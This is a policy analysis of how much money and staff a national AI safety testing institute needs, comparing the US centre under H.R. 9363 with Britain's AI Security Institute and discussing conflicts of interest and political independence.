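The House bill to put the US centre into law, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. For 2027, the Senate had produced only a committee draft, the Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

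When the House Science Committee considered the bill in June 2026, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, Roll Call reported. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in an opening statement published by the committee that funding should perhaps exceed even the proposed amendments, but he did not want the figure to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have voted for the $100 million. Although the members mostly agreed that $20 million was too little, they left it in the bill. The White House itself had requested more for 2027, $27 million.

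Obernolte also proposed removing the bill's limit of 15 "critical technical experts" whom the centre could hire on special pay, but withdrew that amendment too. The limit may matter as much as the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the committee in July that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government before they went back.

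IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what the centre needs. A "limited" centre that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. One that could carry out every task the Trump administration has given it would cost $84 million:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run evaluations and follow AI progress at home and abroad
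- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and deal with industry
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- about $32 million for support staff, overheads, contractors and computing

IFP's estimate includes no money for addressing data harms or studying how AI affects the public, so a wider mandate would cost extra. The estimate may also be too low for testing alone. IFP assumes that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years" before they need major updates, but OpenAI's models have already beaten the hardest cyber range that the UK institute built in 2026.

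### Dividing up the specialists

Splitting a hypothetical institute's budget, first at $10 million a year and then at $80 million, helps show how a wider mandate would affect it.

IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 plus benefits and other employment costs. Suppose the institute also needs one support worker for every eight specialists, at the same cost. Following IFP, it adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and then 10 per cent for contractors and 8 per cent for computing. The cost per specialist is then:

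$350,000 × 1.125 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $511,000

If each specialist costs about $500,000, $10 million pays for 20 specialists and $80 million pays for 160. If half of them test models, the other half are shared among the other four functions.

| Function | Share of staff | With $10m | With $80m | Smallest useful team | Total budget at which the share is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 50% | 10 | 80 | 8 | $8m |
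| Incidents | 15% | 3 | 24 | 8 | $27m |
| Impact studies | 15% | 3 | 24 | 5 | $17m |
| Data harms | 10% | 2 | 16 | 4 | $20m |
| Public information | 10% | 2 | 16 | 2 | $10m |

The shares and the smallest useful team sizes are assumptions, and the team of eight for incidents is the easiest to defend. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week. Someone who works 37 hours a week for 44 weeks of the year averages about 31 hours a week, so the institute needs six people to cover the post, and two more to investigate the reports. For testing, eight people make two teams of four. Five people could run one large experiment at a time, and four could test one company's model for data leaks. Two people are enough to write and check plain summaries of test results.

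A function is nominal when it appears on the institute's website but has too few people to do its basic job. With $10 million, incidents, impact studies and data harms are nominal. Dividing the budget differently doesn't help, because the smallest useful teams add up to 27 people and the institute has 20. With $20 million, the figure in the House bill, it would have six people for incidents, two fewer than it needs. Every function has enough people once the budget reaches about $27 million, which is also what the White House requested.

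The small institute also tests fewer models because of its nominal functions. If testing one model takes four specialists five weeks, and testers spend half their time building new tests, 20 testers can examine 22 models a year and 10 can examine 11.

Small teams are also vulnerable to turnover. If people stay for two years and replacing them takes six months, a team of two loses someone every year, and one person works alone half the time with nobody to check the results. A team of 16 would have the same proportion of vacancies but still have about 12 people at work. The limit of 15 specially paid experts, by contrast, hardly constrains a small institute but constrains a large one more. They would be 15 of 40 specialists at $20 million a year, but 15 of 200 at $100 million.

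The assumptions about cost per specialist and who answers incident calls make a large difference. The UK institute's budget works out at up to £660,000 for each of its 100 or more technical staff, partly because it also funds outside researchers. At $800,000 per specialist, an institute would need about $43 million before every function had enough people. If the cyber agency takes the calls and the institute only reproduces failures and looks for patterns, three people might be enough for incidents, and even the $10 million institute has three. Handing over the calls would therefore do more for the small institute's incident work than doubling its budget, though it would not help with impact studies or data harms.

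### Functions that get in each other's way

Money can't solve every problem with a wider mandate, because some functions make others harder to do honestly.

An institute that works as a partner to developers may hesitate to warn people about them. NIST describes the US centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Staff who need access to a developer's next model have a reason to go easy on its current one. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a competent tester, but if policymakers agreed, the centre would owe part of its budget to lobbying by a company it tests. Money from companies would make the conflict of interest worse. IFP supports creating a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could pay for some of the centre's activities, such as fellowships.

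Britain has already accepted company support for its new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits cost the companies less than their face value. The lab looks for biological threats and may never need to criticise the companies' chatbots. A safety institute should not take support on those terms, because it would need to criticise them.

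A separate warning unit would partly resolve this conflict. If its staff had their own budget and did not negotiate access to models, they would have less to lose by publishing. They would still depend on the testers for evidence, so the institute would have to require testers to give them every serious finding, including those that embarrass a partner.

Promoting AI conflicts with measuring its harms. The Treasury cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth, and it presents its spending on AI security partly as a way to "help drive adoption". Suppose the institute finds that an AI assistant in benefits offices leads to more wrong decisions. A minister who has promised savings from the assistant will not be keen to publish that finding. Giving harm measurement its own budget is of little use if the same minister controls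 both that budget and the one for promoting AI. The measurement has to go to a different department, or to a body that can publish without asking permission.

Creating a new body does not automatically separate the two aims. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor alongside the centre. An outside operator usually runs this kind of laboratory, and it can pay more than the civil service, which would help it recruit. But the laboratory would be responsible for both identifying security risks in AI and promoting American AI products abroad, so it would have the same conflict.

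An institute that takes on regulation risks losing voluntary access to developers' systems. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. A separate enforcement unit inside the institute would probably not reassure developers, who care more about who sees the results than about where the enforcers sit in the organisation. A separate regulator with its own legal right to evidence would reassure them more, though some would still withhold informal information they feared might reach it.

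The last conflict is between urgent and slow work, and the best remedy is a protected budget for the slow work. A major incident that needs ten specialists for three months would occupy half the staff of the small institute and about 6 per cent of the large one. Managers will take people from work without a deadline, usually the year-long study of how chatbots affect lonely people.

Britain is giving its rogue-agent team, the National Agentic Security Unit, its own £40 million, so the institute does not have to spend its research money on emergencies. The unit could also investigate accidents that the institute causes, like the one in July. But it will recruit from the same small pool of engineers as the institute, and if it pays better, some of its recruits will come from there.

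### Who the American staff answer to

Concern about the US centre's independence grew over several months in 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, both White House officials, to help manage it. That month the centre also got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been acting director of the centre. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

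In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official explanation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

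Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings may be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

There is no public evidence that the White House suppressed a report. The centre had stopped publishing before the plan to move its officials became known, and losing two directors in four months would disrupt any small office. But Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved in running the centre since the spring. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office also declined to produce key documents about the wider testing programme, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.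 Since the centre has no legal duty to publish test results, outsiders can't tell whether its silence is due to disorder or to instructions. Because of that uncertainty, a clean result from the centre will now persuade fewer people.

Britain is a good example for those who want an institute to be close to the head of government. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A month after the Budget gave the institute £120 million, Andy Burnham had its directors' warning letter published within a day. The institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra the day after that. An institute can evidently be close to the head of government and still publish unwelcome findings, at least while the head of government wants to hear them.

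In the United States, closeness has so far brought the centre an advocate but little else. Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but the $27 million request for 2027 predates the plan to move its officials. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a safer kind of closeness, a legal right for the director to warn the President directly. Unlike staff who report to officials reluctant to pass on bad news, a director with that right could bypass them.

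### Whether a broad mandate gives protection

A wider mandate might protect an institute by giving more organisations a reason to defend it. If its tests helped the medicines regulator, the data authority and the schools, all three would object when a finance minister tried to cut its budget. If one subject lost political support, the institute could carry on with the others.

An institute with a wider mandate would also have more political opponents. Work on bias or political persuasion involves judgments about what people may say and whom society treats unfairly, and governments change their minds about both. In 2025 Kyle removed bias from the British institute's list and the U.S. Department of Commerce left societal effects out of the American one, while weapons and cyber-attacks stayed on both. Both institutes survived, and a year later a committee voted unanimously for the narrower American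 mandate. On this evidence, the wider functions were the first to be cut and did little to protect the institutes.

A narrow mandate has not kept the US centre safe, however. It was working on little besides national security when it lost its directors and stopped publishing. Testing frontier models had become so important that the White House wanted the testers nearby, and governments are unlikely to ignore an institute that does this work well.

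Legal duties and long-term funding would probably protect an institute better than either kind of mandate. The House bill would authorise the US centre's funding for six years, but it permits the director to publish evaluations without requiring it. A duty to publish within, say, 90 days of a model's release, with exceptions for dangerous details, would have given Congress a legal requirement to point to in August, rather than only a question to ask. The Federation of American Scientists would add a review by the government's auditors after three years and a separate study of the centre's scientific rigour, which would help show whether political pressure had weakened its work.

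Britain's institute has steadier funding because the 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. But ministers can change what it spends the money on without asking Parliament, whereas they would need a parliamentary vote to remove a legal duty from an equality regulator.
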